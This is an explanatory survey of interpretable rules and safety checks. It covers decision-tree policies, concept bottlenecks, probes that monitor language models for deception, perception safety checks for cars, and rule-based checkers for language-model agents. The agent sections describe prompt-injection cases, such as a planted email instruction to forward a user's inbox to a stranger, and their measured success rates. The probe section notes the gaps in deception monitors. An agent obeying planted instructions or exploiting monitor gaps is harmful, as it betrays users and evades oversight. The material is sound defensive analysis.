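The sum is over all states, γ discounts future rewards, and both expectations depend on the action the new tree takes in s. The algorithm repeats these steps and keeps the best tree it finds. Each search finds the best tree for the current values, but the algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best possible policy only if a tree of the chosen size can represent that policy. The algorithm also needs the probability of every transition, and the largest problem in the tests had 7,958 states.

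The results are mixed, and the only comparison is with an earlier tree optimiser, not with neural networks. When Xiong and colleagues started from that optimiser's early solution, the score on one problem rose from 0.05 to 0.64. Another gain, reported as 506%, was from 0.0005 to 0.003.

In one example from Xiong and colleagues, a tiger hunts an antelope on a 5 × 5 grid, and a tree with eight rules covers all 625 states. They explain that in open areas the tiger moves up when it is below its prey. But the condition they give is that the tiger's own height is at most 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a tiger at height 0.25 would move up even if the antelope were on the bottom row. The tree is short enough for a reader to check it against the description and catch this discrepancy.

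Marton and colleagues train decision trees with the same trial-and-error methods used for neural networks. These methods make many small adjustments to a model, which is difficult with a tree because its answers jump from yes to no. Their algorithm keeps the yes-or-no answers when the tree acts, but treats each jump as a smooth curve when calculating the adjustments. The policy is an ordinary decision tree throughout training, so nothing is lost in a conversion at the end.

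*DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) shows how serious that loss can be. An earlier method trains a mixture of many possible programs, then keeps only the most probable one. When it did this halfway through training on a simulated walking robot, performance collapsed and did not recover in the remaining half. DiPRL penalises the entropy H of the mixture during training, so one program gradually dominates. The discarded programs then have a total probability of at most 1 − e^(−H), which is less than 5% if H is 0.05.

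For cart-pole, DiPRL found a program with a single test. It pushes the cart left if

−0.16 − 0.31 × position − 2.1 × speed − 6.6 × angle − 2.3 × angular speed > 0

and right otherwise. If the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole leans 0.1 radians to the right, the sum is −0.82, so the program pushes the cart to the right, back under the pole. It achieves the maximum score of 500.

### Where trees still fall short

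Marton and colleagues compared their directly trained trees with networks and with trees extracted from those networks. Higher rewards are better, including when they are negative:

| Task | Directly trained tree | Extracted tree, up to 8 questions deep | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Mountain car | 94 | 96 | 95 |
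| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

Direct training produced much smaller trees, which averaged about 50 nodes across the experiments, compared with about 292 for the extracted ones. The directly trained trees also did far better than the extracted ones on the pendulum, but they still fell far short of the network on the lunar lander. Marton and colleagues say trees may not be ideal for physical relationships like these. Each question in their trees tests a single quantity, but a good landing depends on height, speed and tilt together.

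Trees do better when the inputs are already categories, such as whether the next square contains lava. In one grid world with lava, the directly trained tree scored 0.953 and the network 0.760. In another, both solved the task, but the tree showed that the agent had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava, not to look for the goal, which had always been in the same corner during training. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did the networks. A new tree trained with random positions solved the task.

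*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes VIPER as limited to problems with few input variables and poorly suited to continuous control. This is too strong as a general rule, since the half-cheetah tree reached 96% of the network's reward, but that tree was far too large to read. Kohler and colleagues' short programs failed to control two other simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper, and no single program of up to 64 nodes matched the network at Tennis. They got better results at Tennis with two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, and a single test to choose between them.

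## What are readable rules worth when a neural network supplies their inputs?

The decision trees that replaced networks in Pong received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles as exact numbers. A self-driving van usually relies on a neural network to identify what is in front of it from camera images. Anyone can read the rule "brake if a pedestrian is ahead", and an engineer can prove that the van stops in time whenever the rule applies. But the van applies the rule only when the network detects a pedestrian, so the proof doesn't cover pedestrians the network misses. The same problem arises when a language model judges whether a rule's condition holds.

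Suppose the detector misses 1 obstacle in 10,000. The rule never applies to those obstacles, so the van fails to brake for 100 of every million, however good its brakes are. The engineers then add a second sensor, which misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, and the van brakes if either sensor reports something. The chance that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

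If the errors are independent, the second factor is 1 in 1,000, and the van misses 1 obstacle in 10 million. But fog, or a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, can make both sensors fail at once. If the second sensor misses 1 in 10 of the obstacles that the first missed, the van misses 1 in 100,000, a hundred times as many. Each sensor's own error rate is the same in both cases, so an auditor can't tell from those rates which case applies.

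### Decision trees on a network's features

The early layers of an image classifier turn an image into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer has a list of weights for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". It multiplies the features by each class's weights, adds up the products and picks the class with the highest total. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, replace only this last layer with a decision tree:

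1. They pair the classes with the most similar weights, then pair the pairs, until all classes hang from one tree.
2. Each endpoint keeps the weights of its class, and each branching point gets the average of the weights below it.
3. For a new image, the tree compares the features with the weights of each branch and converts the results into probabilities.
4. It multiplies the probabilities along the path to each class and picks the class with the highest product.

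They also train the network with an extra penalty for choosing wrong branches. With a mid-sized network, the shares of correct predictions were:

| Dataset | Original network (%) | Neural-backed tree (%) | Ordinary tree on neural features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.97 | 94.82 | 93.97 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.92 | 77.09 | 64.45 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 64.13 | 64.23 | 52.09 |

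On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, the tree reached 76.60% with a stronger network, which scored 77.23% on its own. These are very good results for a tree, but the extra penalty accounts for part of them. When Wan and colleagues trained the network with the penalty and then used its ordinary last layer, it scored 76.96% on CIFAR-100 and 66.55% on TinyImageNet. The tree scored more than two points lower than that network on TinyImageNet.

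A reader of such a tree sees a sequence like "animal, mammal, cat" with a probability for each step. But the tree multiplies the probabilities along each path and picks the answer with the highest product, so it can choose an answer from a branch that was less probable at first. Suppose the first branching point gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.55 and "animal" 0.45. Among vehicles, "car" and "truck" get 0.5 each, and among animals, "cat" gets 0.95. The product is about 0.28 for "car" and 0.43 for "cat", so the tree answers "cat" although "vehicle" was more probable at the first step. This tolerance of early mistakes helps accuracy, but it requires the tree to calculate every path. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, argue that a related type of tree, which averages the answers from all its paths,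 is a black box for this reason.

The names of the steps are also guesses. Wan and colleagues add them afterwards from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. If the classes below a branching point are cats and dogs, they name it "mammal", the most specific category that contains both. The network may have grouped them by something else, such as background or colour. In *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020), an article about the method, the same team explains that they can find such names for only some of the branching points for ImageNet.

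Wan and colleagues tested a tree's names on images from 71 classes it had never seen. The branching point between "animal" and "vehicle" sent 74.8% of the images to the correct side. The original network's final answers fell on the correct side for 66.1%, so the tree had learned the distinction better. But it still missorted a quarter of the images on a question that a reader would consider simple.

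They also asked people to find the one wrong prediction among three images without seeing the final answers. People who saw the tree's steps found it in 237 of 600 responses, compared with 87 of 600 for people who saw heat maps of influential pixels. The paper presents this as a nearly threefold improvement, but random guessing would be right about 200 times in 600. About 37% of the tree's errors occur at the last step, which participants couldn't see, so the test was hard. Even so, the result is weak evidence that the steps help people catch mistakes.

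Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán use a stricter tree, in which each image follows a single path. They replace the last few layers of a trained network with a tree fitted to those layers' outputs. Each question in the tree tests a weighted sum of a few neurons, and the tree often has only one endpoint per class. They report that its predictions are identical or very close to those of the layers it replaces. A person can retrace the path exactly, but the inputs are still unlabelled neurons, so the researchers look for the part of the image each neuron responds to. In pictures of clothing, for example, one neuron that separates shoes from bags responds to the area where a shoe has a gap at the front and a bag has a corner.

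### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model gives the inputs names from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a network g to predict concepts that people have chosen, such as "bone spur" in a knee X-ray. A second model f then predicts the severity of arthritis from the concepts alone:

prediction = f(g(x))

where x is the image. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can correct that concept, and f calculates a new grade. A standard network has no such value to correct.

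There are several ways to train the two parts. Independent training fits f to the true concepts. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to its predictions. Joint training fits both together, so that g can adjust its concepts to improve the final answer. Koh and colleagues compared all of them with a standard network. One task was to grade X-rays using 10 concepts, and another was to identify 200 bird species in photographs using 112 attributes, such as wing colour:

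| Model | Error in X-ray grade (root mean square) | Wrong bird species (%) | Wrong bird attributes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5 | 9.3 (from a probe) |

The bottleneck does not worsen predictions on the X-rays, but it lowers accuracy on the birds by 2 to 7 points. With 112 attributes, an attribute error of 3.4% means almost four wrong attributes per photograph on average.

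How much an auditor can read depends on f, the function that combines the concepts. For the birds, f is a regression, so the auditor can list the 112 weights that count for or against a species, but the 22,400 weights for all 200 species are far too many to survey at once. For the X-rays, f is a small neural network with three layers. The auditor can see which concepts went in and change them to see what happens, but can't read how f combines them.

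### Linear probes

A linear probe leaves the network as it is and reads its internal activations, the numbers its units produce while they process an input. Engineers collect activations for inputs that do and don't have some property, then fit a logistic regression:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Developers used such probes in 2025 and 2026 to monitor language models, for example for signs of deception. A probe takes little extra compute because the network has already calculated h. If an alarm from the probe blocks the output, the probe acts as a supervisor, even though its inputs come from the model it supervises.

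A logistic regression is usually among the easiest models to read, but one used as a probe may have thousands of weights on units without names. An auditor can read its threshold and the rule for what happens after an alarm, but can't tell why a particular activation counts towards "deception". Unlike a concept bottleneck, the probe isn't something the network's answer passes through, so the network can use information that the probe never detects.

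A probe's accuracy depends on whether the network happens to represent the property in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. In the bird experiment, probes on the standard network got 9.3% of attributes wrong, about three times as many as the bottleneck models. On the X-rays, the probes' error was 0.680, versus about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. These were image networks from 2020, so the figures don't measure how well probes work on current language models.

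Probes are harder to use when the behavior they detect is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive conversations and raises a false alarm in 1% of honest ones. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, a million conversations contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe catches 95 of these but also raises 9,999 false alarms. A written rule that cut off every flagged conversation would be easy to read, but more than 99% of the conversations it cut off would be honest.

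### Concept leakage

A concept's score may carry information unrelated to its name. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, using images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every image of a 4 or a 5, so the true answer for both concepts was always "no". With equal numbers of odd and even digits, a model given only those true answers could do no better than 50%.

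The concept bottleneck model was correct in 69% of cases. Its first network gave probabilities instead of a plain "no", and these varied with the shape of the digit. For example, a 9 might get a slightly higher score for "is a 4" than a 0 would. The second network learned to use such differences to guess whether the digit was odd. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the first network before the second, so training didn't reward it for passing on hints about odd and even digits, but its scores contained them anyway.

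Joint training can make leakage worse. In another of their tests, models had to predict whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but had concepts for only the first two. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A model given the true values of both concepts scored 0.875, while the jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999 because it passed information about the third number through its concept scores for the first two.

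Leakage undermines the reason for having a bottleneck. A doctor may read that a high score for "increased tremors" points to Parkinson's disease, even though the score also reflects something else in the recording. Correcting a concept can even make the final answer worse. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that a person's correction contains only the intended information, so it removes the extra information the second model relied on.

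Checking whether the concepts are accurate doesn't reveal leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that even accurate concepts can leak, and that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly reduce performance. An auditor can instead compare the model's accuracy with the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* defines leakage as the amount by which the model exceeds that limit. In the digit experiment, the model's accuracy is 69% and the limit is 50%, so the leakage is 19 percentage points.

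A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs by how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and two variants about 0.1. A fourth design scored only 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. The scores come from one training run per design, so small differences between them mean little.

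Using yes-or-no concepts instead of probabilities would have removed the leak in the digit experiment, provided the network correctly answered "no" each time. This isn't a complete solution, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal more about an image than one might expect.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

In a reasoning shortcut, the network satisfies every rule during training but gives the concepts the wrong meanings. This can happen when developers check only the final answers. A small digit-adding exercise shows how. A network looks at two images and names a digit from 0 to 4 for each, and a fixed rule adds the two digits. The training data contain only these sums:

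- 0 + 0 = 0
- 0 + 1 = 1
- 2 + 3 = 5
- 2 + 4 = 6

The first two sums force the network to read 0 and 1 correctly, but the others don't determine how it reads 2, 3 and 4. If the network reads every 2 as a, it has to read every 3 as 5 − a and every 4 as 6 − a. The training sums come out right for a = 2, which is the correct reading, but also for a = 3 and a = 4. With a = 3, the network reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. When it later sees a 3 and a 4, the rule adds 2 and 3 and gives 5 instead of 7.

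This exercise proves that the error is consistent with the training data, but not that a network would make it. If a network did, testing it on the same four sums could not expose the error. Reading the rule could not expose it either, because the addition is correct.

A van could have the same fault. Suppose its rule is "brake if there is a pedestrian or a red light", and its engineers train the network only on whether the van should have braked. The network could report every pedestrian as a red light, and the van would still brake every time. If the engineers later added the rule "sound the horn if a pedestrian steps into the road", the horn would not sound for pedestrians. Both rules would be correct and readable, but the log would wrongly record each pedestrian as a red light.

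### Labelling the concepts

The direct remedy for a shortcut is to train the network on the concepts as well as the answers. In the digit exercise, labelling some images of the digit 2 is enough. That fixes a = 2, and the sums then determine how the network must read 3 and 4.

Real tasks need many more labels. Labelling 112 attributes in each of the bird collection's 11,788 photographs takes about 1.3 million judgements. Koh and colleagues found these labels noisy and replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most photographs of crows showed black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow. This removes many errors, but the label then describes the species instead of the photograph. A network can then score well on "black wings" by recognising a crow from its beak.

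Correct labels don't prevent leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues trained their first network on correct labels for "is a 4" and "is a 5", and its scores still leaked. An auditor therefore needs to test the concepts on fresh, independently labelled cases and also test for leakage.

### Checking the network with geometry

For some rules, engineers can avoid relying on a network. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, examined four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which there were public investigation reports. In each, the car failed to detect an obstacle or disregarded it. They therefore applied the Simplex idea to perception. A neural network drives the car, and a simple program looks for obstacles with a laser scanner and brakes if the network has missed one in the car's path.

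To avoid a collision, the program has to detect where the car can't drive, but it doesn't have to recognise what is there, such as a pedestrian. Bansal and colleagues in effect replace "brake if a pedestrian is ahead" with "brake if anything tall enough is ahead", which can be checked using geometry.

The scanner sends out beams at fixed angles, one above another. On a flat road, the points where neighbouring beams land form a nearly horizontal line. If the slope between neighbouring points changes by more than 10 degrees, the program treats the upper point as part of an obstacle. From the angles of the beams, Bansal and colleagues derive a condition under which this step always detects an obstacle:

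height ≥ k × distance + b

The constants k and b depend on the scanner and the program's settings. The condition gives the distance at which the program is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height, and therefore a maximum safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the car's braking deceleration, L is the computing delay and D is the distance available for stopping. In the simulated car, a is 7.5 m/s², L is 0.01 s and the obstacle is the rear of a saloon car, 0.75 m high. The limit is 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h, which implies that D is only about 21 m. The scanner has a range of 100 m, but at long distances its beams are too far apart to guarantee a detection.

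This is a much better basis for an audit than a network's test score, because an auditor can recalculate each step and question each number. For instance, the formula assumes a delay of 0.01 s, but the team measured up to 0.038 s for obstacle detection and 0.010 s for the steps that follow. With the combined delay of 0.048 s, the limit falls slightly, to 17.4 m/s (about 63 km/h). Weather has a larger effect. By the paper's rule of thumb, the scanner's range shrinks tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog, which lowers the limit to about 44 km/h in haze and 13 km/h in dense fog.

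Bansal and colleagues tested the program on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, a company that operates driverless taxis. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the program had missed none. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the program dividing one vehicle into several pieces. The result is encouraging, but it depends partly on the researchers' own judgement of their program.

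They also ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle at different speeds and distances. In a third of them, they removed the obstacle from the network's output. Below the speed limit, the worst outcomes were the same as for a car that braked fully from the start. Above it, there were more collisions than in that ideal case.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and it assumes that the scanner works. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground, not the later steps that filter out false alarms. If a deer jumps into the road and the network detects it, the program leaves the decision to the network, even if the car then hits the deer, because the program cannot judge whether swerving would be worse.

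### Letting the check use the network's output

The geometric check has no lane information, so it may brake unnecessarily, for example for a car parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the check use the network's lane detection. The car then brakes fully for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything further away.

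Safety standards normally prohibit a verified component from using unverified information. The paper proves that an exception is safe if the unverified output neither feeds into the function being checked nor depends on it. Lane detection qualifies if it doesn't use the list of obstacles and the obstacle detector doesn't use the lanes. If only the obstacle detector fails, the check still catches the error.

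If lane detection fails too, the borrowing adds risk. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident with probability f₁ = 0.1, an unchecked obstacle error does so with probability f₂ = 0.9, and a lane error misleads the check with probability f₃ = 0.5. When both functions fail, the paper's formulas give:

| Design | Formula | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.10 |
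| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.505 |
| Network alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.91 |

The paper calls the extra risk marginal, but with these numbers it is five times the older design's risk. How much that matters depends on how often both functions fail together. The paper's definition of independence allows both functions to use the same sensors, so they could still fail from a common cause. In the test system, a single network produces both outputs from the same camera and laser data, so glare or an unfamiliar road could make both wrong at once, as with the van's two sensors.

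The team tested the design in the driving simulator CARLA, with ten runs for each combination of design and scenario. They replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road, so that the network behaved as if the obstacle weren't there. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the network alone crashed in every run, while both Simplex designs stopped in every run. With an obstacle in the neighbouring lane, nobody crashed, but the designs differed in how often the car finished its route:

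| Design | Routes completed | Average time when completed (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10.5 |
| Perception Simplex | 1 of 10 | 15.3 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 7 of 10 | 15.1 |

This is a large improvement in one type of situation, a parked obstacle in clear weather with no other traffic. The researchers assumed correct lane detection throughout, so the tests don't show what happens when it fails.

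The check can also send the missed obstacle's location to the route planner, so that the car can steer around it instead of stopping. The CARLA network couldn't accept such information, so the team tested this part in another simulator, where the car finished 29 of 39 runs. They haven't yet tested both parts together.

### Putting a number on the detector's errors

Where no geometric check exists, engineers can at least measure how often the detector fails and design the rules around that figure. If a detector misses none of n independent test obstacles, its true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 7,565 Waymo obstacles would give a limit of about 1 in 2,500, but that is too optimistic because many of them are the same vehicles in successive measurements and so aren't independent. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent obstacles without a miss,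 and showing one below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million.

Engineers can handle distance errors similarly. Suppose they measure how far a detector overestimates the distance to 999 obstacles and sort the errors by size. If the next obstacle comes from the same conditions, the detector's error will be no larger than the 990th smallest with a probability of at least 99%. If that 990th error is 1.5 m, the car that had to brake at 42.81 m should brake at a measured distance of 44.31 m. The rule stays just as readable, and engineers can state how often the margin should be enough.

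But 99% is weak protection for a car that measures the distance ten times a second, because one failure in 100 measurements means one every ten seconds on average. The figure is also an average over the test conditions. A detector could meet it overall and still fail for most pedestrians at night, if few of the 999 obstacles were pedestrians at night. An auditor should therefore ask for separate figures for each condition in which the system will operate, and for a record of how often two detectors failed on the same obstacle.

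## How are written rules enforced on language-model agents?

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads the user's request and proposes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as "send email" with a recipient and message body. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next call. Some calls, such as payments and deletions, are hard to reverse, so developers can put a checker between the model and its tools. The checker allows, changes or refuses each call before it is carried out.

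The checker also defends against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. A developer can tell the model to ignore such instructions but can't be sure that it will. A rule-based checker applies the same rules to a tool call whatever led the model to propose it. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that agents affect the outside world only through tool calls. A tool call also has a fixed structure that a program can test, unlike the model's reasoning.

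Such a checker resembles a shield, but engineers compute a shield from a model of the agent's surroundings, and such a model rarely exists for an office or an airline's booking system. People therefore write the rules by hand or have a language model draft them, and these rules don't guarantee that the agent will always have a safe next step. For example, the rules might let an agent cancel a customer's flight and then block the replacement booking.

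### A rule for bank transfers

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), one or more predicates, and an enforcement (what happens if all the predicates are true). In plain form, one of their rules is:

- Trigger: the agent is about to transfer money.
- Predicate: the recipient is not a verified family member.
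- Enforcement: ask the user to confirm.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning her son. The agent proposes a transfer to Bob's account. This activates the rule, and the checker looks up the account in a list of verified family members. The son's account is on the list, so the predicate is false and the payment goes through. If the agent had picked the account of a new colleague also called Bob, the predicate would be true. The user would then get a request to confirm the payment and could stop it.

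The result depends on the code behind the predicate. If that code compares first names instead of account numbers, both payments go through, even though the rule's three lines are unchanged. An auditor therefore has to read the code and the list as well as the rule.

A rule can also respond to a change in the surroundings, such as the start of rain, or to the end of a task. Instead of asking the user, it can stop the agent or carry out a fixed action. It can also have the language model reconsider its plan, but that returns the decision to the black box.

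### Tests on code, a robot and a car

Wang and colleagues first gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. In two categories, the rules flagged nothing because the agent's programs didn't contain the fault that the instructions asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%, in line with the paper's claim of over 90%. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs, found 58 harmless and let them run, so about one alarm in six was false.

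The second test used an agent that controls a robot arm. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard, but it carried out none once the rules were added. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list, such as houseplants. This rule alone handled 96 of 250 risky cases. The share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

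In the third test, rules from an earlier project kept a self-driving system within the law in all eight scenarios, which included a red light and driving in fog.

The checks take very little time. Evaluating the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds on average for the programming agent, whose tasks took 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, whose tasks took 9.82 seconds. These figures leave out the time a user needs to answer a request for confirmation.

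Wang and colleagues wrote the code rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. The results are therefore good evidence that short rules can stop known hazards, but little evidence that they can stop hazards nobody has described. The code test also contained no safe tasks, so it doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

### Permissions that change during a task

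A fixed set of rules suits an agent with one job better than an office assistant, because sending email may be necessary for one of the assistant's tasks and suspicious for another. In Shi and colleagues' Progent system, a language model therefore writes a list of permitted calls for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. The checker blocks any call that isn't on the list.

One of their examples starts with a user who asks the agent to do what Alice's email says:

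1. The first list permits only a search for that email.
2. The email asks the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service. The language model proposes to permit reading emails, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack.
3. The agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model proposes to permit posts to that name only.
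4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The list doesn't include sending email, so the checker blocks the call.

The language model that updates the list might also follow the planted instruction and propose to permit the email, so a solver like Z3 from the Pong proof compares the old and new lists. If every call on the new list was already on the old one, the change takes effect automatically, as in step 3. If the new list permits anything more, as in step 2, someone has to approve it. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement and prove.

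The proof doesn't establish that the approvals are right. A useful request from Alice and a planted one from a stranger both arrive by email, and the approver has to tell them apart. Progent can also be set to approve every expansion automatically, which removes the protection. On AgentDojo, a test collection of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained useful.

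*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent checks tool calls but not the agent's written answers. A planted instruction could therefore still make the agent give the user a false summary.

### Rules about the past and the origin of data

An email to an outside address may be harmless if it summarises a public report, but not if it contains a secret file. The call itself may look the same in both cases. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a checker whose rules can refer to everything that led up to a call. FORGE records each message, tool call and result as an event, together with the earlier events it may depend on. Its rules are in Datalog, a language from database research. Three of them, slightly simplified, are:

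deny(a) if external_send(a), tainted(a) and has_secret(a)

tainted(e) if untrusted_input(e)

tainted(e) if depends_on(e, d) and tainted(d)

The last rule applies to its own results, so the label "tainted" spreads from an untrusted document, through any number of steps, to everything that may depend on it. The label "has_secret" spreads in the same way.

Suppose an agent reads a document from a supplier, then an internal file marked as secret, and then proposes an email to an outside address. The email depends on both documents, so it is labeled both tainted and secret, and FORGE blocks it. If the agent had read only the supplier's document, the email would be tainted but not secret, and this rule would allow it.

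FORGE assumes that a message from the language model depends on everything in the conversation the model received. This is cautious, because nobody can tell which parts the model used. But if the conversation includes a secret file, FORGE can block an email that has nothing to do with that file.

Rules about history can also cover work procedures. In one case study, a programming agent may publish its code only after security scans have covered every recent edit. In another, five agents search a US government database of drug labels, and each needs a supervisor's approval from the current session before searching. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With it, they made none and still answered correctly in all 15 trials. The average time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because a blocked agent had to get approval and try again.

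Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no action that breaks the rules takes effect, provided that every relevant action passes through the checker and the recorded facts are true. A rule such as "no secret file leaves the company by email" then holds for the whole system, whichever language model it uses. But if nobody has marked the payroll file as secret, the rule doesn't apply to it, just as a braking rule doesn't apply to a pedestrian the detector misses.

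CaMeL, another defence against prompt injection, fixes the agent's steps before the agent reads any untrusted text. Palumbo and colleagues describe it as planning first and executing afterwards, which separates control flow from data flow. For the request "send Alice the meeting notes", the plan could be a program that finds the notes, looks up Alice's address and sends the email. Text in the notes could affect what the email contains, but it couldn't add a payment, because the program has no step for one. An auditor could read such a program before it runs. However, a fully fixed plan couldn't handle the request "follow the instructions in Alice's email", because the agent learns the steps only by reading the email.

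### What the checks cost in completed tasks

Palumbo and colleagues tested two sets of FORGE rules on AgentDojo. The strict set, taken from an earlier system called FIDES, blocks any call with serious consequences once the agent has read untrusted text. The other set checks whether the user requested the action and where its target, such as an email address, came from. They also tested a simple filter, for which a language model chooses the permitted tools from the user's request. In every case below, the software also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results:

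| Checker | Tasks completed without attacks (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 72.5 | 14.1 |
| Simple tool filter | 73.4 | 69.5 | 3.1 |
| FORGE, rules on origin | 62.5 | 63.8 | 0.9 |
| FORGE, strict rules | 33.2 | 34.4 | 0.6 |

With the strict rules, the agent fails most of its tasks. The rules on origin are about as secure and let the agent complete almost twice as many tasks, but its completion rate is still 21 percentage points lower than with no checker. The simple filter prevents most of the attacks and lowers the completion rate by only 10 points. Which is best depends on how much harm a successful attack could do. The last column counts some attacks on FORGE as successful even though FORGE blocked their tool calls. Without these, the attack success rate is 0.2% for the rules on origin and 0.3% for the strict rules. The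 remaining successful attacks involved the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check in this test.

A checker can also increase the number of completed tasks. In tau2-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and must follow the company's written rules. Palumbo and colleagues translated these rules into Datalog and tested three language models from different companies. With the checker, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop.

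The improvement came from cases in which FORGE blocked something. Success rose by 31.1 percentage points in the 33 combinations of airline task and model with at least one blocked action. A blocked agent receives an explanation and can correct its mistake. On AgentDojo, the rules often stopped actions that the task needed, whereas on tau2-bench they mostly stopped actions that would have made the agent fail. But one of the three models did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE (81.0%, down from 82.5%).

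### Predicates that need judgement

A program can test whether a payment exceeds $500 or an address is on a list. The same data always gives the same answer, and an auditor can repeat the test. Other conditions, such as "the message is insulting" or "the customer has a good reason to cancel", require judgement. Developers often use a language model to judge these, so the rule's outcome depends on a black-box model.

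*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) combines both kinds of predicate. It uses GPT-4o to extract rules from laws and company handbooks and express them in linear temporal logic, the notation engineers also use for shields. When an agent proposes an action, the system finds the relevant rules and uses various tools to decide whether each predicate is true.

It doesn't treat the rules as absolute. Chen and colleagues expect some of the extracted rules to be inaccurate, so each rule has a weight learned from data. The probability of an outcome is proportional to

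e^(sum of the weights of the rules it obeys)

The system permits an action if its probability minus the probability of not acting is at least a threshold ε.

Suppose two rules apply, with weights of 2 and 0.5, and that not acting obeys both. An action that breaks only the lighter rule gets a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.62 for not acting, a difference of −0.24. An action that breaks only the heavier rule gets 0.12, compared with 0.88 for not acting, a difference of −0.76. If ε is −0.3, the system permits the first action. An auditor who reads only the rules would wrongly expect the system to block that action because it breaks a rule.

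In tests with agents that use websites, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of rule violations and raised a false alarm in 4.8% of safe cases. It is useful as a detector, but because it misses about one violation in ten, it is not enough for a bank that must never make a certain kind of payment.

In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) have a panel of language models vote on each change to a company's computer systems, instead of using rules for the main judgement. They give the example of an agent that deletes a folder of backups to free up space because it misunderstands the folder's name. The agent has permission to delete files, and the command is valid. A written rule could protect the folder only if someone had thought to write it beforehand.

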